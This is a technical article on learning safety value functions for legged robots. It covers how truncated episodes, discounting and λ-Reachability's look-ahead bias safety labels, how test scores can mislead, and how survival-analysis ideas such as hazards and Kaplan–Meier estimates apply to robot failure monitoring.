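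Suppose the drifting robot's signal is −1 on the platform and 1 once it has fallen off. One run starts at x = 0 and ends safely at 0.5. Another starts at 0.5 and reaches the edge at its last step, so V(0.5) = 1. Applying the equation to the first run then gives V(0) = max { −1, V(0.5) } = 1. The model can learn that 0 is unsafe even though no run from 0 includes a fall.

Much shorter episodes would also work. The robot moves only 12.5 cm in 250 steps, but eight such episodes laid end to end cover the whole metre, and the last one contains the fall.

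This works only if the data include steps out of the states where other episodes end. If every episode starts at 0, they all end at 0.5, and no recorded step leads out of 0.5. The equation then doesn't constrain V(0.5), so V(0) depends on whatever value the model happens to output there. Pardo and colleagues recommend randomising the starting states for this reason. Perturbing the start so that some episodes begin at 0.5 would supply the missing steps.

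When pushes and slips make the future random, a similar equation works with probabilities. Ganai, Gong and colleagues, in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), prove that the chance φ of ever violating a constraint satisfies

φ(x) = max { 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise , average of φ(x′) }

In a task like Chen and colleagues' collision task, where balls never stop coming, φ could be 1 at every state. The answer from an unlimited horizon would then be correct but useless for deciding when to dodge.

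### Why the equation has several solutions

If a chain of episodes ends in a failure, the value of every state before it is determined. A safe chain never ends, so the equation may not determine its values. For a robot that marches on the spot and returns to exactly the same state, the equation is V(x) = max { −1, V(x) }. The true value is −1, but 0.2 or 50 would also satisfy the equation. As So and colleagues point out, any sufficiently large constant satisfies it for all states at once.

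The true value V is the smallest solution. If W is any solution, W(x) is at least ℓ(x) and at least W(x′). Applying this repeatedly shows that W(x) is at least as large as the signal at x and at every later state, so it is at least V(x). The only labeling error an exact solution over all states can make is to mark a safe state as unsafe.

In theory, starting with very low estimates leads to the smallest solution. After k rounds of updates, each estimate equals the worst signal in the next k steps, and it rises to V as k grows. But a neural network makes errors, and the maximum preserves any overestimate. If the network once assigns the marching robot a value of 0.2, every later update will keep that value.

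Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Critics via a Non-Contractive Binary Bellman Operator*, study a yes-or-no version of the equation in which the system may choose its actions. They prove that every solution except one identifies a set of states in which some policy can keep the system safe forever. The exception is useless because it marks everything unsafe. Their method keeps the equation exact, but to avoid the useless solution it needs a few states known before training to be persistently safe, such as a pendulum close to upright.

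### What discounting costs

The more common remedy comes from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*. They add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ max { ℓ(x) , V(x′) }

The update is now a *contraction*, meaning it brings any two sets of estimates closer together, here by multiplying the distance between them by at most γ. It therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it. For the marching robot, the solution is −1. If γ is 0.99, an estimate that starts at 0.2 moves 1% of the remaining distance toward −1 at each update.

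But the solution is no longer the true safety value. Suppose the signal is −1 until a failure, where it is 1, and let v_d be the discounted value d steps before the failure. Then v₀ = 1, and for every earlier step

v_d = −(1 − γ) + γ v_{d−1}

Adding 1 to both sides gives v_d + 1 = γ (v_{d−1} + 1), so

v_d = 2γ^d − 1

The value of a state d steps before the failure is negative when γ^d is below one half. With γ = 0.99, this happens when d exceeds ln 2 / −ln 0.99 ≈ 68.97, so a state 69 or more steps before the failure is scored safe even if the model has learned the equation's solution perfectly. At 50 steps a second, the warning comes less than 1.4 seconds before the failure.

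This result is less surprising if γ is read as the probability that an episode continues for another step, which is how *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) describes it. The discounted value is then the average worst signal over episodes of random length, so discounting in effect truncates the future again. A state 69 steps before a failure has a slightly less than 50% chance of reaching it before the episode stops, so the average is just below zero.

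For the drifting robot, the predicted boundary would lie 3.45 cm from the edge of the platform. A model trained directly on the truncated labels put it at 25 cm, so here the remedy does more harm than the original problem. A discount closer to 1 looks further ahead but corrects errors more slowly:

| γ | Steps before failure from which states score safe | Rounds of updates that shrink any error to 1% |
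|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 or more | 44 |
| 0.99 | 69 or more | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 or more | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 or more | 46,050 |

The distances also depend on the signal. If the failure scores 0.1 instead of 1, states 10 or more steps away from it score as safe with a discount of 0.99, because a milder failure has less weight against the safe steps before it.

The discounted "safe" set is also not invariant. A robot 70 steps from its fall has a negative score that turns positive two steps later, whereas the true V never rises along a run. Lowering the alarm threshold from 0 to −0.73 would catch failures up to 200 steps away, but it would also flag a robot that briefly reaches −0.5 and then recovers for good. In Castellano and colleagues' pendulum test, a discounted model with γ = 0.9999 kept every episode safe only at cautious thresholds, which left it fewer actions to choose from.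 They note that there is no straightforward way to derive the right threshold from γ.

Discounting errs towards "safe" because stopping early can only hide a failure. Hsu and colleagues found the opposite for tasks in which a robot must reach a goal without failing on the way. A run that stops before the goal doesn't count as a success, so discounting makes the estimate too cautious.

Many methods raise γ during training so that discounting stabilises the early estimates but distorts the final ones less. So and colleagues gradually remove the discount until they recover the original equation. Chen and colleagues raised γ in their discounted baseline from 0.9 to only 0.99, so even a perfectly trained baseline would have had the 69-step limit.

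El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount the signal itself. With the signs used here and a fixed policy, their equation becomes

V(x) = max { ℓ(x) , γ V(x′) }

A failure of size 1 that lies d steps ahead now contributes γ^d, which is small but positive. The equation has a single solution, which is positive exactly when a failure is coming. But with γ = 0.99, a failure 1,000 steps away gives a value of about 0.00004, while every persistently safe state has a value of 0. A neural network would have to be extremely accurate to tell them apart. Because all persistently safe states have the same value, the solution also doesn't show how large their safety margins are.

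*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gets a contraction without a discount. It divides a fixed period into time slices and solves them backwards from the end, so that each slice can use the solution to a later one. This method can determine whether a system can stay safe until time T, but it still relies on a finite horizon.

### λ-Reachability's training target

The discounted equation also learns slowly, because each update passes information back by only one step. A warning about a fall 100 steps away needs at least 100 updates to arrive, and it picks up errors on the way. Chen and colleagues designed λ-Reachability to look many steps ahead at once. For each training example, the method

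1. draws a random look-ahead length n, which equals k with probability (1 − λ)λ^(k−1),
2. finds the worst recorded signal m_n over n steps, beginning with the current one,
3. keeps the model's estimate for the state n steps ahead with probability δⁿ, and otherwise replaces it with −1,000,000, which the maximum ignores,
4. uses the larger of the two numbers as the target.

Chen and colleagues set λ and δ to 0.99. With these values and no cut-off, the look-ahead averages 100 steps. The model's estimate remains 61% of the time after 50 steps and 13% of the time after 200.

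Suppose the next 50 signals are all −1 and the model estimates a value of 0.8 for the state after them. The target is 0.8 with probability 0.61 and −1 otherwise, or about 0.09 on average, so the estimate still counts as a warning, though a weaker one.

Dropping the estimate some of the time makes the update a contraction. Chen and colleagues prove that each update shrinks any error at least by the average of δⁿ, which works out at

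(1 − λ)δ / (1 − λδ) = 0.0099 / 0.0199 ≈ 0.50

Errors therefore halve with every full round of updates. The discounted equation with γ = 0.99 can need 69 rounds to achieve the same.

### Why the solution never exceeds the true value

Chen and colleagues also prove that the method's solution approaches V as λ approaches 1. Their proof shows the direction of the error at any smaller λ.

Imagine that the model already knows the true value V, and apply one update. If the method keeps the estimate for the state n steps ahead, the target is max { m_n, V(x_{t+n}) }, which equals V(x_t). If the method drops it, the target is m_n, which covers only part of the future and so cannot exceed V(x_t). The average target is therefore

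E [ δⁿ V(x_t) + (1 − δⁿ) m_n ] ≤ V(x_t)

where E is the average over look-ahead lengths. One update can only lower the true values or leave them unchanged. Lower estimates never lead to higher targets, so further updates cannot raise them again. Because the update is a contraction, the estimates converge to its only solution, which must lie at or below V.

The solution is also at least as large as the average of m_n, since every target includes m_n. As λ approaches 1, the look-ahead grows without limit and this average rises to V. The solution lies between the average and V, so it also approaches V.

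When λ is below 1, even a perfectly trained model can therefore misclassify an unsafe state as safe, but it never misclassifies a persistently safe state as unsafe. Truncation causes errors in the same direction.

The size of the error can be worked out for a signal that is −1 until a failure scores 1. With λ = δ = 0.99 and no cut-off, the value d steps before the failure is

2 · 0.99^d · (1 + 0.01d) − 1

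It is negative from 167 steps onwards, so the warning comes up to 3.3 seconds before the failure, compared with 1.4 seconds for the discounted equation. This is probably enough for most falls on flat ground, but not for the drifting robot.

Chen and colleagues describe λ as the control for accuracy and δ as the control for stability, which they count as an advantage over a single discount. In the limit, this separation holds. But they train with λ fixed at 0.99, where δ affects accuracy as well:

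| δ (with λ = 0.99) | Largest share of an error left after one round | Steps before failure from which states score safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 70 or more |
| 0.9 | 8% | 79 or more |
| 0.99 | 50% | 167 or more |
| 0.999 | 91% | 798 or more |

The trade-off between stability and accuracy remains, but it is much less severe. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, lowering δ made the model miss more unsafe states, which agrees with the direction of the effect.

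### The cut-off look-ahead

The proofs allow n to be any whole number, but recordings are finite. Chen and colleagues therefore cap n at 200 steps or the end of the recording, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The argument that the solution never exceeds V still holds, because it does not depend on how n is drawn. But the argument that the solution approaches V fails, because the look-ahead stays at 200 steps or fewer however close λ is to 1. Anything further away can affect the solution only through estimates that the method sometimes drops. In the example above, the cut-off lowers the point at which states start to score safe from 167 steps to 139, provided that 200 recorded steps are always available.

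Near the time limit, fewer recorded steps remain, so a state's target depends more on the estimates for the states that follow. The last state never gets a target of its own. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their practical method "can be biased" by the cut-off, and they leave deriving the size of the bias to future work.

Two further choices also keep the estimates low. The model starts with an estimate of −2 everywhere, which is lower than any real signal, and bootstraps from the lower of two networks' estimates. Chen and colleagues call both conservative because they stop false alarms from spreading backwards through the maximum. Failures in the data later correct estimates that are too low.

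That correction requires other episodes that cover the state where a run ended. Without them, the state's estimate can rise only through what the network infers from similar states. If it doesn't rise, the target for the run is its worst recorded signal, and bootstrapping reproduces the truncated label it should have corrected. For a safety monitor, it may be better to err toward pessimism. Lee and colleagues also combine two estimates, but they keep the more pessimistic one, so a state counts as safe only if it is safe under both.

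### Time-outs that count as endings

Pardo and colleagues studied the same problem in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a model estimates the discounted sum of future rewards. When an episode reaches a true end, the target is the last reward alone. At any other step, the target is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. A program that treats a time-out as a true end therefore gives the same state two different targets, depending on whether the time limit has been reached. A model whose input doesn't include the time learns roughly the average of the two.

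Imagine a robot that hops forever, earns a reward of 1 per step and always looks the same to the model. With a discount of 0.99, its true value is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If episodes stop after 200 steps and the program treats each stop as an ending, one update in 200 counts the future as worthless. The estimate v then settles where

v = 1 + 0.99 · (199/200) · v

which gives about 67. A third of the value disappears, although nothing about the robot has changed.

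Pardo and colleagues propose continuing to bootstrap when a time limit ends an episode. They trained a simulated hopper in 200-step episodes, 40 times with this change and 40 times without it. Seven of the 40 hoppers trained with the change lasted a million steps, while the best hopper trained without it lasted 7,238.

The direction of the error depends on the assumption about what happens after the time-out. Assuming no further rewards makes a successful hopper look worse than it is, while assuming that no worse signal will follow, as in Chen and colleagues' V̄, makes a robot look safer than it is.

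The remedy is now easy to program because Gymnasium reports true endings and time-outs separately, but recorded robot data often lack this distinction. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) evaluates robot arms from episodes marked only "success" or "timed out". These records don't show whether an arm that timed out was about to succeed or would never have succeeded, and standard methods count both cases as failures.

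Wang and colleagues first train a model on the successful episodes, then use it to correct the scores in the others. If a timed-out episode passes through a state that also occurs in a successful one, that state and those before it get better scores. On a cloth-folding task with 75 successful and 75 timed-out training episodes, the model identified states on the way to success more than twice as well as the next-best method, which was the same method without the correction, but it was slightly worse at identifying failures.

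Images from two episodes are never identical, so the network has to treat states as shared when they are similar enough. Wang and colleagues found no definite boundary for how similar that is. The correction helped least when a simulated arm had to place a square nut on a peg, because successful and failed attempts often looked the same until something went wrong.

In safety learning, mistaking two different states for the same one can cause both false alarms and missed failures. For example, two robots may have identical height maps when only one is about to fall down a staircase. A model that treats them as sharing a state may warn about the robot on level ground or miss the other's fall.

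## What test scores against truncated labels can show

Engineers usually test a safety monitor on rollouts labeled by the same rule as the training data. Chen and colleagues do this in their simulation tests, so truncation can distort both what the monitor learns and how good it appears.

### The three scores

The *early-warning score*, which Chen and colleagues call temporal recall, uses only episodes that contain a failure. If an episode starts at step t₀, fails at t_fail and gets its first warning at t_warn, its score is

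max { 0 , t_fail − t_warn } / (t_fail − t₀)

A robot that falls at step 200 after a first warning at step 50 scores 75%. The *value error* is the average of (V̂ − V̄)² over all states, where V̂ is the model's estimate and V̄ is the worst recorded signal. The *missed-failure rate* is the share of unsafe-labelled states where V̂ is zero or less.

Chen and colleagues compared λ-Reachability with a one-step baseline, which learns from the discounted equation, and a supervised baseline, which learns V̄ directly. The simulation results were:

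| Task | Model | Early-warning score | Value error | Missed-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | λ-Reachability | 99.98% | 0.09 | 0.21% |
| | One-step | 22.05% | 1.04 | 49.31% |
| | Supervised | 99.99% | 0.05 | 0.09% |
| Rough ground | λ-Reachability | 97.92% | 0.08 | 6.49% |
| | One-step | 21.94% | 0.40 | 59.68% |
| | Supervised | 99.35% | 0.09 | 2.71% |
| Collision | λ-Reachability | 99.40% | 0.13 | 6.12% |
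| | One-step | 22.61% | 0.18 | 60.47% |
| | Supervised | 99.72% | 0.14 | 2.05% |

λ-Reachability is far better than the one-step baseline at recognising recorded failures. The value error hardly shows this in the collision task, where it is 0.13 for one model and 0.18 for the other.

If the failures are ball hits, at least about 70% of the test states have the label "safe", which is the only label that truncation can make wrong. Before a ball hits the robot, V̄ is 1, so a model that calls such a state safe has a squared error of at least 1. The one-step baseline misses 60% of the unsafe states, yet its average error is only 0.18, so at most about 30% of the states can be unsafe (0.18 / 0.60).

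### Scores that reward false alarms

A monitor that warned at every state would have a perfect early-warning score and a missed-failure rate of zero. The value error is the only one of the three scores that would penalize it. False alarms would also lower classification accuracy, which Chen and colleagues plot over the course of training, but their results tables do not include a false-alarm rate.

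The early-warning score depends only on the first warning, so even random warnings can score well. Suppose a monitor warns at 5% of steps, chosen at random. If the robot falls at step 100, the first warning comes at about step 19 on average, for a score of 81%, even though the monitor misses 95% of unsafe states.

False alarms could matter in the collision task because the robot's state contains no information about a ball the simulator has not launched yet. An early-warning score of 99.4% is plausible if most first hits come from a ball already in the air at the start. If they come from later balls, the model must be warning without evidence. A false-alarm rate would help distinguish these explanations.

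According to *Fall Prediction for Bipedal Robots* (2023), longer warning times generally come with more false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) and *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) therefore report both for their failure detectors. On one set of robot-arm tasks, the monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* gave an early alarm in 48% of failing episodes, compared with 39% for a version that stopped learning after deployment. It also had fewer early false alarms (7.3% compared with 9.0%), so the improvement did not come from warning more readily. An alarm counted as early if it came before the shortest time in which the robot had ever completed the task, which may still be too late to prevent the failure.

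Even a few false alarms can make a monitor not worth using. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robot arms that stop and start again after an alarm. Under its cost model, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would break even at false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. Above that, the unnecessary restarts would outweigh the detector's savings.

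### Results on the physical robot

For the hardware tests, Chen and colleagues trained the models in simulation and applied them to recordings of people pushing a real G1 or throwing balls at it. They also tested λ-Reachability with λ = 0.5, which shortens the average look-ahead from 100 steps to two.

| Task | Model | Early-warning score | Value error | Missed-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
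| Flat ground | λ = 0.99 | 80.91% | 0.19 | 20.31% |
| | λ = 0.5 | 84.26% | 0.24 | 18.77% |
| | One-step | 62.07% | 0.44 | 45.21% |
| | Supervised | 84.42% | 0.27 | 19.92% |
| Collision | λ = 0.99 | 73.59% | 0.48 | 30.54% |
| | λ = 0.5 | 48.78% | 0.58 | 48.35% |
| | One-step | 13.52% | 0.75 | 72.20% |
| | Supervised | 79.63% | 0.48 | 23.21% |

On flat ground, the short look-ahead gave earlier warnings than every other version except the supervised baseline, whose warnings came at almost the same time. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make the real robot's distant future hard to predict, so a model trained with a long look-ahead transfers less well. The long look-ahead did better in the collision task, where a motion-capture system tracks the ball's smooth flight.

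This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The short look-ahead scored about three points higher, while the standard deviations of the two scores were 5 and 12 points. Chen and colleagues also trained the hardware models for 10,000 steps instead of 2,000, which gave warnings more time to spread backwards through short look-aheads.

Some of λ-Reachability's lead on the physical robot probably comes from extra training penalties. Its hardware versions had these penalties, including one for predicting the wrong sign, and the one-step baseline did not. With λ = 0, λ-Reachability looks ahead one step and is nearly the same method as the baseline. In simulation, their early-warning scores on flat ground were close, at 26% for λ-Reachability and 22% for the baseline. On hardware they were 74% and 62%, and in the collision task 41% and 14%.

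### How truncation affects each score

The missed-failure rate uses only states with a recorded failure after them, and the early-warning score uses only episodes with one. These labels are correct, but both scores leave out every failure that comes after the time limit. If L is the share of unsafe states whose failure comes too late to be recorded, the true missed-failure rate is

m = (1 − L) · m_early + L · m_late

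where m_early is the rate for recorded failures and m_late the rate for later ones. The test measures only m_early.

The value error and the classification accuracy also use states labelled safe, and some of those labels are wrong. If V̄ is −1 at a state where the true value V is 1, a perfect model has a squared error of 4 there. If 5% of the states are mislabelled this way and the other labels are correct, the perfect model's value error is 0.2, which is higher than λ-Reachability's in any of the three simulated tasks.

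In an invented example, a test contains 1,000 states, of which 700 are persistently safe, 200 lead to a failure within the episode and 100 lead to a failure after it. Monitor A misses 2 of the 200 early failures and 90 of the 100 late ones. Monitor B misses 2 of each. Each monitor gives a false alarm at 7 of the 700 safe states.

| | Monitor A, measured | Monitor A, true | Monitor B, measured | Monitor B, true |
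|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed-failure rate | 1% | 31% | 1% | 1.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.1% | 1% | 13.1% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 98.1% | 90.1% | 89.3% | 98.9% |

Monitor A's reported missed-failure rate is 2/200, or 1%, but its true rate is 92/300, or about 31%. Monitor B correctly warns of 98 late failures, but the test counts all 98 warnings as false alarms. B's measured accuracy is therefore nine points lower than A's, although its true accuracy is nine points higher.

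Wrong test labels can cause similar reversals elsewhere. In an example from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the image classifier NASNet scores higher than ResNet-18 on the original labels but lower on corrected ones. The paper also found that rankings in its benchmarks generally stayed the same after the labels were corrected. This is less reassuring for truncated labels, because their errors all favour monitors that fail to warn of late failures.

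### What the supervised baseline can show

The supervised baseline learns from V̄ and is tested against it. Its missed-failure rate of 0.09% on flat ground shows that a network can predict recorded failures from the robot's state. λ-Reachability comes close to this result without using V̄ as its target, which is good evidence that its learning method works. But if the safe labels were wrong in the same way in training and testing, both models could still get these scores.

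In the drift example, a model that best fits the truncated labels puts the boundary at 0.75 m. It agrees with 83% of the labels, and its missed-failure rate measured against them is 25%. The true rate is 67%, because the robot always falls off the platform eventually. A perfect monitor would call every state unsafe and agree with only 33% of the labels.

In the simulated flat-ground task, a robot that loses its balance falls quickly, so L is probably small and λ-Reachability's measured rate of 0.21% may be close to the true one. Its rates of about 6% in the simulated rough-ground and collision tasks are harder to interpret, because stairs and new balls can cause failures after the recording ends.

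### Correcting the scores

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a study ends before some patients fall ill. They call these patients *censored*, because they know only that the illness had not appeared by the last observation. In *Position*, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out that both the training and test data include censored patients, so the scores have to allow for them. They reviewed 92 papers and found that about 72% used scores that did not match the papers' aims, often without stating or correcting for their assumptions about censoring.

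*On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* (Prince, Bommert and colleagues, 2025) explains that leaving out censored patients gives too much weight to those who fell ill early. The usual remedy is to weight each observed case by 1/G, where G is the probability that the study would have lasted long enough to observe it.

The same idea can correct a missed-failure rate. Suppose failures are equally likely at every point of a 1,000-step episode. A state 100 steps before a failure then has a 90% chance of getting the correct label, and a state 800 steps before one has a 20% chance. Their weights are 1/0.9 and 1/0.2. If a monitor misses 9 of 900 recorded states of the first kind and 100 of 200 of the second, the raw rate is 109/1,100, or 9.9%. The weighted rate is

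(9/0.9 + 100/0.2) / (900/0.9 + 200/0.2) = 510 / 2,000 = 25.5%

This correction works only if states near the time limit are as likely to fail as the others. That is doubtful when every episode begins with a push, because most robots still walking near the end have recovered from it. The weights also cannot account for failures more than 1,000 steps away, because the data contains none.

The false-alarm rate needs a different correction, because truncation turns correct warnings into apparent errors. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, study data in which some positive cases have labels and all other cases, positive or negative, do not. Biologists have such data when an experiment can confirm a protein's function but a failed experiment does not rule it out. Applied to truncated labels, their formula for the true false-alarm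 rate is

η = (η_measured − αγ) / (1 − α)

where α is the share of states labelled safe that lead to a failure, and γ is the share of those states for which the monitor warns. In the invented example, α is 100/800, or 12.5%. Monitor B has a γ of 98%, so the formula turns its measured 13.1% into the true 1%.

In practice, a tester knows neither α nor γ. Using the detection rate for early failures as γ assumes that the known positive cases are a random sample of all positive cases. Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015) make the same assumption in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. Recorded failures are not a random sample, because they are the ones that came soonest. With γ set to the early detection rate of 99%, Monitor B's corrected rate is 0.9%, which is nearly right. Monitor A's is −12%, which is impossible, so A must detect late failures less often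 than early ones.

### What to report

In medicine, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, ask researchers who test a prediction model to state how far ahead it predicts, how long they followed the patients and how many had the predicted outcome. A guideline for orthopaedics, *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, also asks them to justify the length of follow-up. A report on a robot safety monitor would need similar information:

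- **Episode length and endings.** Give the time limit in steps and seconds, and say how many episodes reached it.
- **Starting conditions.** *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends describing these and how they relate to the conditions in training. For a safety test, they include the size and timing of any pushes.
- **Time-to-failure distribution.** If nearly all failures come in the first three seconds of a 20-second episode, few may be missing. If robots are still falling at a steady rate in the last second, more falls will probably follow. Chen and colleagues recommend matching the average look-ahead to the usual time to failure, but their results do not include this distribution.
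- **Steps left at each labelled state.** Apparent false alarms that become more common towards the time limit may be correct warnings of failures after it.
- **Missed failures and false alarms within a fixed time.** Kamarudin, Cox and Kolamunnage-Dona (2017), in *Time-dependent ROC curve analysis in medical research*, describe scores that count a patient as a case if the illness appears by time t and as healthy otherwise. The same person can be healthy at one year and a case at five. A robot monitor could have separate scores for failures within one, five and 15 seconds, calculated from states with at least that much recording left.
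- **Results on a longer test run.** Run the timed-out episodes for longer and give the share that then fail. This is the only item on the list that can directly reveal failures after the original time limit.

As in the drift example, testers can restart from saved states instead of repeating whole episodes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulator's state during each run and later ran 128,340 continuations from 10,083 saved states. They first checked that a restored run without random disturbances reproduced the original. But each continuation still ended by step 220 of the original run, so one that started at step 200 had at most 20 steps left. A test of lasting safety would have to give every continuation a new, longer limit.

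It makes sense to continue rollouts first from states that are labelled safe but trigger a warning from the monitor. In the invented example, Monitor B has 105 of these, and 98 of them lead to a failure. Checking only such states would not reveal Monitor A's main weakness, because its 90 missed late failures are among the 783 safe-labelled states where it gives no warning. New runs from a random sample of 100 of those 783 states would reveal about 11 failures if they lasted long enough.

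## Failure rates when a safe ending is an unfinished observation

Running timed-out episodes for longer shows how many of them fail later, which can be all of them if random disturbances never stop. In Chen and colleagues' collision task, for example, the simulator keeps launching balls at the robot. Suppose a ball comes every four seconds and has a 2% chance of hitting. An episode contains five balls, so about 90% of episodes (0.98⁵) end without a hit. But in an hour the robot faces 900 balls, and its chance of avoiding them all is about 1 in 79 million.

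### Constant and shrinking hazards

The *hazard* is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. At 50 steps a second, these balls amount to an average hazard of 0.0001 per step. If the hazard is the same number p at every step, the chance of getting through T steps is

(1 − p)^T

With p = 0.0001, the probability of surviving T steps is 90% for 1,000 steps, 37% for 10,000 and 0.005% for 100,000. It approaches zero as T grows, so no state is persistently safe, and every "safe" label is false if it means safe for all time. The mean time to failure is 1/p = 10,000 steps, or 200 seconds, which is only ten times the length of an episode.

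The labels also depend on when in the episode a state occurs. A robot walking normally is labeled "unsafe" in 9.5% of episodes at step 0 but in only 1.0% at step 900, although it faces the same risk at both steps. Without randomness, longer episodes make the labels more accurate. Here they would eventually make every label "unsafe", which would be correct but would not distinguish a robot walking normally from one about to be hit.

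A safe ending is stronger evidence of lasting safety if the hazard shrinks over time. Suppose a push at step 0 creates a hazard of 0.001, which shrinks by 1% at every step as the robot recovers. About 90% of these robots also reach step 1,000, but nearly all of the survivors then walk forever, because the hazards over all steps add up to only 0.1. If no single hazard is 1, a robot has a nonzero chance of walking forever if and only if its future hazards have a finite sum.

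The table shows the expected failures in 2,048 episodes:

| Hazard | Failures in steps 1–500 | Failures in steps 501–1,000 | No failure by step 1,000 | No failure ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 95 | 90% | 0% |
| Shrinking | 194 | 1 | 90% | 90% |

Both have the same share of safe endings, but their failures occur at very different times. Recording only "safe" or "unsafe" for each episode loses the timing. Even the timing cannot reveal a hazard that first appears after step 1,000, such as a staircase.

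### Walking as a metastable process

Physicists call a system *metastable* if it stays in one condition for a very long time but is certain to leave it eventually. For example, a recording on magnetic tape slowly fades in storage. *Metastable Walking Machines* (Byl and Tedrake, 2009) applied the idea to walking.

One of Byl and Tedrake's models is a *rimless wheel*, which rolls downhill on the ends of its eight spokes. On a constant slope of 8°, the wheel settles at 1.21 radians a second and rolls forever. They then drew a new slope at random for each step, from a bell curve centred on 8° with a standard deviation of 1.5°. With these random slopes, the wheel always stops eventually, because enough shallow slopes in a row slow it too much. On average this takes about 643,600 steps, so 99.8% of 1,000-step tests would end without a failure.

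To calculate this, they divided the wheel's possible speeds into 250 values and added one state for failure, which the wheel never leaves. If T_ij is the chance of moving from state i to state j in one step, the mean number of steps to failure from i is

m_i = 1 + Σ T_ij m_j

where the sum covers every state except failure. The wheel takes one step, and then has the mean number of steps left from wherever it lands.

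The second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix T, λ₂, is the chance of surviving another step once the starting speed no longer matters. It is 0.999998446, so the hazard settles at 1 − λ₂, or about 1.6 in a million. The third-largest eigenvalue is about 0.5, so the influence of the starting speed roughly halves at every step. The mean time to failure therefore differs by less than 1% between a slow start and a fast one.

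A constant hazard is therefore a reasonable description of some walking machines after their first few steps, and a label on a single state can carry very little information. Byl and Tedrake note that the wheel is unusual in this respect. Their two-legged model, the compass gait walker, is highly sensitive to how it starts.

Whether a fall is certain depends on how strong the disturbances can be. In *On the mechanical contribution of head stabilization to passive dynamics* (2020), the slope under a two-legged walker follows a bell curve, and the chance of a fall tends to 1 however slight the variation. *Stochastic stability analysis of legged locomotion using unscented transformation* (2022) claims more broadly that a legged robot "will definitely fall" because of random outside effects. That follows only if some disturbances, however rare, are strong enough to overwhelm the robot. If disturbances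 have a firm upper limit, an invariant set may exist and the hazard may be exactly zero. A robot can therefore be persistently safe in a simulator that draws its pushes from a limited range, but not in a crowd.

### Mean time to failure or safety for a stated period

If no state is safe forever, engineers need a different target. Suppose that a robot is either walking steadily or stumbling. At each footstep, a steady robot has a 1% chance of starting to stumble. A stumbling robot has a 10% chance of falling at the next footstep and otherwise recovers. The mean numbers of footsteps to a fall satisfy

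m_steady = 1 + 0.99 m_steady + 0.01 m_stumbling

m_stumbling = 1 + 0.9 m_steady

The steady robot takes a mean of 1,010 footsteps before falling, and the stumbling one takes 910. These means are close because most stumbling robots recover and then walk for a long time. The chance of falling within the next two footsteps differs much more, at 0.1% for the steady robot and 10% for the stumbling one, so a monitor should predict that chance instead of the mean. Ju and colleagues' one-second labels also cover a short window.

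The mean time to failure is better suited to comparing whole policies. The head-stabilization study used it to compare two walkers with stable gaits that would never fall on flat ground. But the mean can hide early failures. The robot whose hazard shrinks after a push has an infinite mean time to failure because 90% of its runs never end in a fall. Nearly all of the other 10% end within 10 seconds. For a robot that works one-hour shifts, the chance of lasting an hour without falling is easier to interpret.

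*Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019) calculated mean times to failure for learned walking policies the same way Byl and Tedrake did. The method needs a finite list of states. A full grid with ten values for each of the G1's 123 inputs would have 10¹²³ cells, so for a humanoid, mean times to failure usually have to come from rollouts.

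### The survival curve

Most of the rollouts stop before a failure, just as medical studies often stop before a patient falls ill. For each patient, statisticians record how long the observation lasted and whether it ended with the patient falling ill.

A robot that falls at step 400 has the record (400, failed). One still walking at the 1,000-step time limit has the record (1,000, stopped). This second record is a *censored observation*, which Chen and colleagues' rule treats as an infinite time to failure.

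The *survival curve* S(t) gives the chance of having no failure up to step t. The *Kaplan–Meier estimate* of this curve divides the time into the moments at which failures occur. At each one, it takes the share of the runs still under observation that did not fail, and it multiplies these shares together. Here is an example with ten runs, four of which an engineer stopped early to free up a computer:

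| Step | Event | Runs under observation just before | Share that did not fail | Estimated S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 failure | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 300 | 2 runs stopped | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 500 | 1 failure | 7 | 6/7 | 77% |
| 600 | 2 runs stopped | 6 | 1 | 77% |
| 800 | 1 failure | 4 | 3/4 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 3 runs reach the time limit | 3 | 1 | 58% |

Counting the four stopped runs as safe would give 70%, and leaving them out would give 50%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each run until it fails or observation stops. If every run without a failure continues to the same time limit, the estimate is the share of runs that have not failed by each step.

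After step 1,000 there are no more data, so the estimate ends there.

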